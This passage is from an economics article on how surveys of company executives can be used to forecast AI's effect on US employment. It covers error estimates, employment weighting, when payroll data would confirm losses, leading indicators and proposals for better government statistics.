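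She would all but adopt the survey's figure. But chance is the smallest of the errors. The values that researchers assign to the answer boxes could move the result by about 0.25 points either way. Executives could also be wrong together. In 2020 firms expected the share of days worked from home to rise by about 11 points, and it rose by about 20. If they have missed half of AI's effect in the same way, the reading is out by 0.7 points, and they could just as well have exaggerated it. Combining the three errors gives:

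√(0.1² + 0.25² + 0.7²) = 0.75

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.31

−0.2 + 0.31 × (−0.7 + 0.2) = −0.35

AI would reduce US employment by about 1.1 million jobs over three years under the first assumption and by about 560,000 under the second, which is much easier to defend.

A second survey may help only a little, because both panels may share the same misjudgement. If the CFO Survey and the SBU had unrelated errors of 0.75 each, their average would have an error of 0.53, but if the 0.7 is a misjudgement that both panels share, the average still has an error of about 0.73. Repeating the same survey is more useful, because errors that stay the same between waves cancel out when the forecaster looks at the change.

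### From firms to the whole economy

The first step is to weight each firm's answer by its employment, which can reverse the sign of the result. In the CFO Survey, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their staff by 0.7% in 2026, and smaller firms expected a rise of 0.08%. Large firms are well under 1% of US firms, so an average that counts every firm equally is a rise of almost 0.08%. They also have roughly half of private-sector jobs:

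0.5 × (−0.7) + 0.5 × 0.08 = −0.31

The forecaster then has to allow for jobs that no respondent can report. The survey leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which makes its results too pessimistic about jobs. In the US, new firms employ between 2 and 3 million people in their first year. If AI raised that by a tenth, it would add 200,000 to 300,000 jobs a year, about half the loss that CFO Survey executives expected for 2026. Closures make the results too optimistic, since few executives will forecast the end of their own firm.

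Extra demand could matter more than either. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% but output by only 0.8%, and that gap roughly matches the 0.7% fall in employment. If higher wages and profits or lower prices led people to buy about 0.6% more, firms would need about as many workers as before. Some executives may already have included part of this extra demand in their sales forecasts, so a forecaster can't simply add it all back.

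The survey also misses most of the jobs that come from producing AI. An electrical contractor that hires 30 people to wire a data centre would truthfully report that its own use of AI has had no effect on its staff numbers. The results therefore make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is while the building boom lasts, and those jobs could go when it ends.

Nobody has measured these omissions well. If the forecaster guesses that together they add 0.1 points, with an error of 0.5, her estimate for total employment becomes a fall of 0.25%, with an error of about 0.65 points. The plausible range then runs from a fall of about 1.5% to a rise of 1%, so even with a survey of 6,000 executives, she can't be sure that AI will reduce total employment.

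### When payrolls would show the loss

CFO Survey executives expected AI to remove about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or 42,000 a month. In recent years BLS has put the margin of error on a monthly payroll change at about 130,000 jobs either way, at 90% confidence. That corresponds to a standard error of about 79,000. Monthly losses add up steadily, while unrelated sampling errors partly cancel, so a constant loss eventually stands out. If it has to reach twice the accumulated error to be convincing, the wait is:

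months = (2 × 79,000 ÷ monthly loss)²

| Jobs lost to AI in a year | Monthly loss | Months until the loss stands out from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 190,000 | 16,000 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 42,000 | 14 |
| 1 million | 83,000 | 4 |
| 2 million | 167,000 | 1 |

The first row shows the forecaster's cautious estimate for existing firms, 560,000 jobs spread over three years. In practice she would not have to wait 100 months, because BLS's yearly correction removes most of the sampling error. The bigger difficulty is knowing how many jobs the economy would have added without AI.

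From 2011 to 2019, an unusually calm period, the US added between 2 and 3 million jobs a year, and a typical year differed from the average by about 300,000. A loss of 500,000 in one year is 1.7 times that, which is suggestive. After two years the comparison is:

1,000,000 ÷ (√2 × 300,000) = 2.4

If AI began to remove 500,000 jobs a year in January 2026, total payrolls would show it convincingly around the start of 2028. The executives had answered the survey by January 2026, so if they were right, their answers came about two years before payrolls could confirm them.

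Even two years may be optimistic, because the normal pace of job growth has changed. Forecasters expected 90,000 new jobs in November 2026, less than half the monthly average of the 2010s. Slower immigration or an ageing workforce can lower job growth month after month, and a forecaster who overestimates the normal pace by 42,000 a month will see the same shortfall that AI would have produced. More data won't correct that mistake. Payrolls by industry offer a better chance of detecting AI's effect, since executives expected more than three-quarters of the cuts to come in finance and high-skill services, where the loss would be larger relative to total employment.

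Surveys lose their lead over official data when change is sudden. A loss of 2 million jobs a year would show up in payrolls within a month or two, and probably earlier in weekly claims for unemployment insurance. The four-country questions on AI run only twice a year, so the latest answers could be six months old by then. Those answers would have given an early warning only if executives had planned the cuts before that round.

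### What slow and fast change would look like

Firms usually change their spending and plans before their headcount. Managers approve a budget, more staff start using the tools, and some vacancies stay empty before the number of employees falls. The table lists survey readings in roughly that order, with rough guesses at where each would stand a year from now.

| Reading | Survey | Latest | Slow diffusion | Rapid change |
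|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median planned AI spending per employee, large firms | CFO Survey | $258 | $300 to $400 | Above $1,000 |
| Median share of workers using AI, service firms that have adopted it | New York Fed | 17% | 20% to 25% | Above 40% |
| Service firms using AI that hired fewer people because of it | New York Fed | 15% | 15% to 20% | Above 30% |
| Expected effect on employment over three years, US | SBU | −1.2% | −1% to −1.5% | Below −3% |
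| Firms using AI | BTOS | 25% | About 30% | 35% or more |
| AI users reporting lower employment | BTOS | 2% | 2% to 3% | Above 5% |

The share of firms using AI is the least helpful measure, because a firm can adopt AI years before its business changes much. Planned spending should react early but may give false alarms, as plans often do. According to The Straits Times, more than half of the UK finance chiefs Deloitte surveyed expected AI to cut jobs, but most said adoption was at an early stage, with only a quarter of the planned change achieved. Only a third expected higher profit margins over the next year. If large savings on staff were close, more should have expected higher margins, though rising costs elsewhere could offset the gain. The share of planned change that firms have completed would be worth tracking. A jump from a quarter to a half within a year would be more alarming than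 another rise in the share of firms with plans.

Precision weighting is poorly suited to forecasting AI's effects because it assumes that the truth is about as likely to lie above the estimate as below it. The possible effects are skewed, with a small chance of a very large one. A forecaster can instead give each scenario a probability and revise it when a new survey result arrives.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Chicago Fed, provide a starting point. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers and forecasters with a proven record of accuracy. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. Suppose that the New York Fed's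 hiring figure then doubles to 30%, and that the forecaster considers such a jump three times as likely under rapid change as otherwise. The odds go from 14 to 86 to:

3 × 14 to 86 = 42 to 86

That is a probability of 33%. A single surprising reading should therefore more than double her estimate without convincing her. The starting figure may be too high, because Karger and colleagues' scenarios describe what AI can do rather than what firms have adopted, and adoption may lag by years.

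### What forecasters do with surveys today

The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reports that executives in the DMP expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by about 0.6% a year for three years. The Bank projected that potential productivity, the level the economy can sustain without overheating, would grow by 0.6% in 2026, 0.7% in 2027 and 0.8% in 2028. AI gains on the scale that executives expected would be nearly as large as all the growth the Bank projected.

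The Bank attributed the projected pickup to business investment and the fading effects of Brexit. It did not add the DMP figure to that pickup, but cited it when discussing the risk that growth might be higher. It relied more directly on firms' plans when it discussed investment. Businesses had told its regional agents that they would meet future demand with automation and AI rather than more staff, which fitted its forecast of fairly strong investment.

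Caution about the 0.6% is reasonable, because executives use the word "productivity" loosely. But the weighting formula gives a survey no weight only if its error is enormous. The Bank may have judged that its projection already included some of AI's gains. If so, publishing the amount would help anyone trying to use both numbers. The weight the Bank gives the survey could eventually affect interest rates, because faster productivity growth lowers firms' labour costs per unit of output, and the Bank wrote that this could justify looser policy. It hasn't been decisive so far. When the Bank raised its rate to 4% in November 2026, both key judgements in that month's *Monetary Policy Report* concerned energy prices and inflation.

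Economists in Karger and colleagues' study seem to rely more on history than on surveys. The median respondent expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from governments and private forecasters. As reasons for not expecting a bigger change, economists cited past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier technologies. The paper does not list firms' own expectations among the main reasons.

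Firms' answers would be relevant to a forecaster. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI would improve. Executives know little about the pace of AI research, but they have some idea of what their firm would do with a better tool.

Forecasters can also use firms' answers to check experts' forecasts. If progress is rapid, experts expect AI to remove about 10 million jobs by 2050. Spread evenly, that is a little over 400,000 a year, fewer than CFO Survey executives expected AI to remove in 2026 alone, without assuming rapid progress. The executives may be overestimating job losses, or the experts may be underestimating them. Both could also be roughly right, because the experts forecast the whole economy and the executives left out new firms and extra demand.

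### Better questions and better records

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations for better data on AI, most of which use existing US government surveys and records. He wants the Annual Business Survey to ask about AI every year and BTOS to carry its longer set of AI questions annually. Each should keep a constant core of questions and change the others as needed. He also accepts that definitions must be updated as the technology changes, which conflicts with keeping the wording constant. Statisticians can update the wording and still compare results over time by asking the old and new questions side by side for a few rounds, to measure how much the new wording changes the answers.

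The questions he would consider adding include some on how intensively firms use AI. These would help with the early rows of the table above, which now depend on small regional or voluntary panels.

He would also add AI questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which BLS asks employers each month how many openings, hires, quits and layoffs they had. Employers could report how many hires and departures were due to AI, and a group of senators has asked for similar figures. With counts, a forecaster wouldn't have to guess what "more than 5%" means. But a job that a firm never filled is neither a hire nor a departure, so the survey would also need a question about vacancies that firms cancelled because of AI.

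Goldschlag would link firms' answers to the staff records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds from state unemployment insurance data. These records cover nearly all private employers, but they arrive about nine months late and don't include workers' occupations. Washington State already requires employers to report occupations, and tax returns could supply them in other states. A federal directory of new hires could provide hiring data sooner, because employers must report each hire within 20 days and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. If firms' answers were linked to that directory, researchers could see within a few months whether firms that planned to hire less because of AI actually did.

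Goldschlag suggests expanding a method that identifies AI start-ups from the text of applications for employer tax numbers. Expanding it would give forecasters an early estimate of one of the gains that executives can't report, though it would miss new firms that use AI without mentioning it in their applications.

Following the same firms for longer would help too. The Census Bureau replaces the BTOS sample every summer, so nobody can compare a firm's three-year plan with what it later did. Keeping even 10,000 firms in the sample for three years would make that comparison possible.

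None of the eleven recommendations covers scoring forecasts in public, which would cost very little. Each survey could publish its forecasts with the date they fall due, then add the outcome and a score:

score = 1 − (firms' squared errors ÷ benchmark's squared errors)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the benchmark scores 0. Firms' first five BTOS forecasts of AI use, from September 2023 to the winter of 2025–26, score about 0.86 against a benchmark of no change and about 0.28 against a crude benchmark that adds 2 points to the current rate. The same method would work for AI spending and headcount, which firms can count, but not for the number of jobs AI has removed, which nobody can observe.
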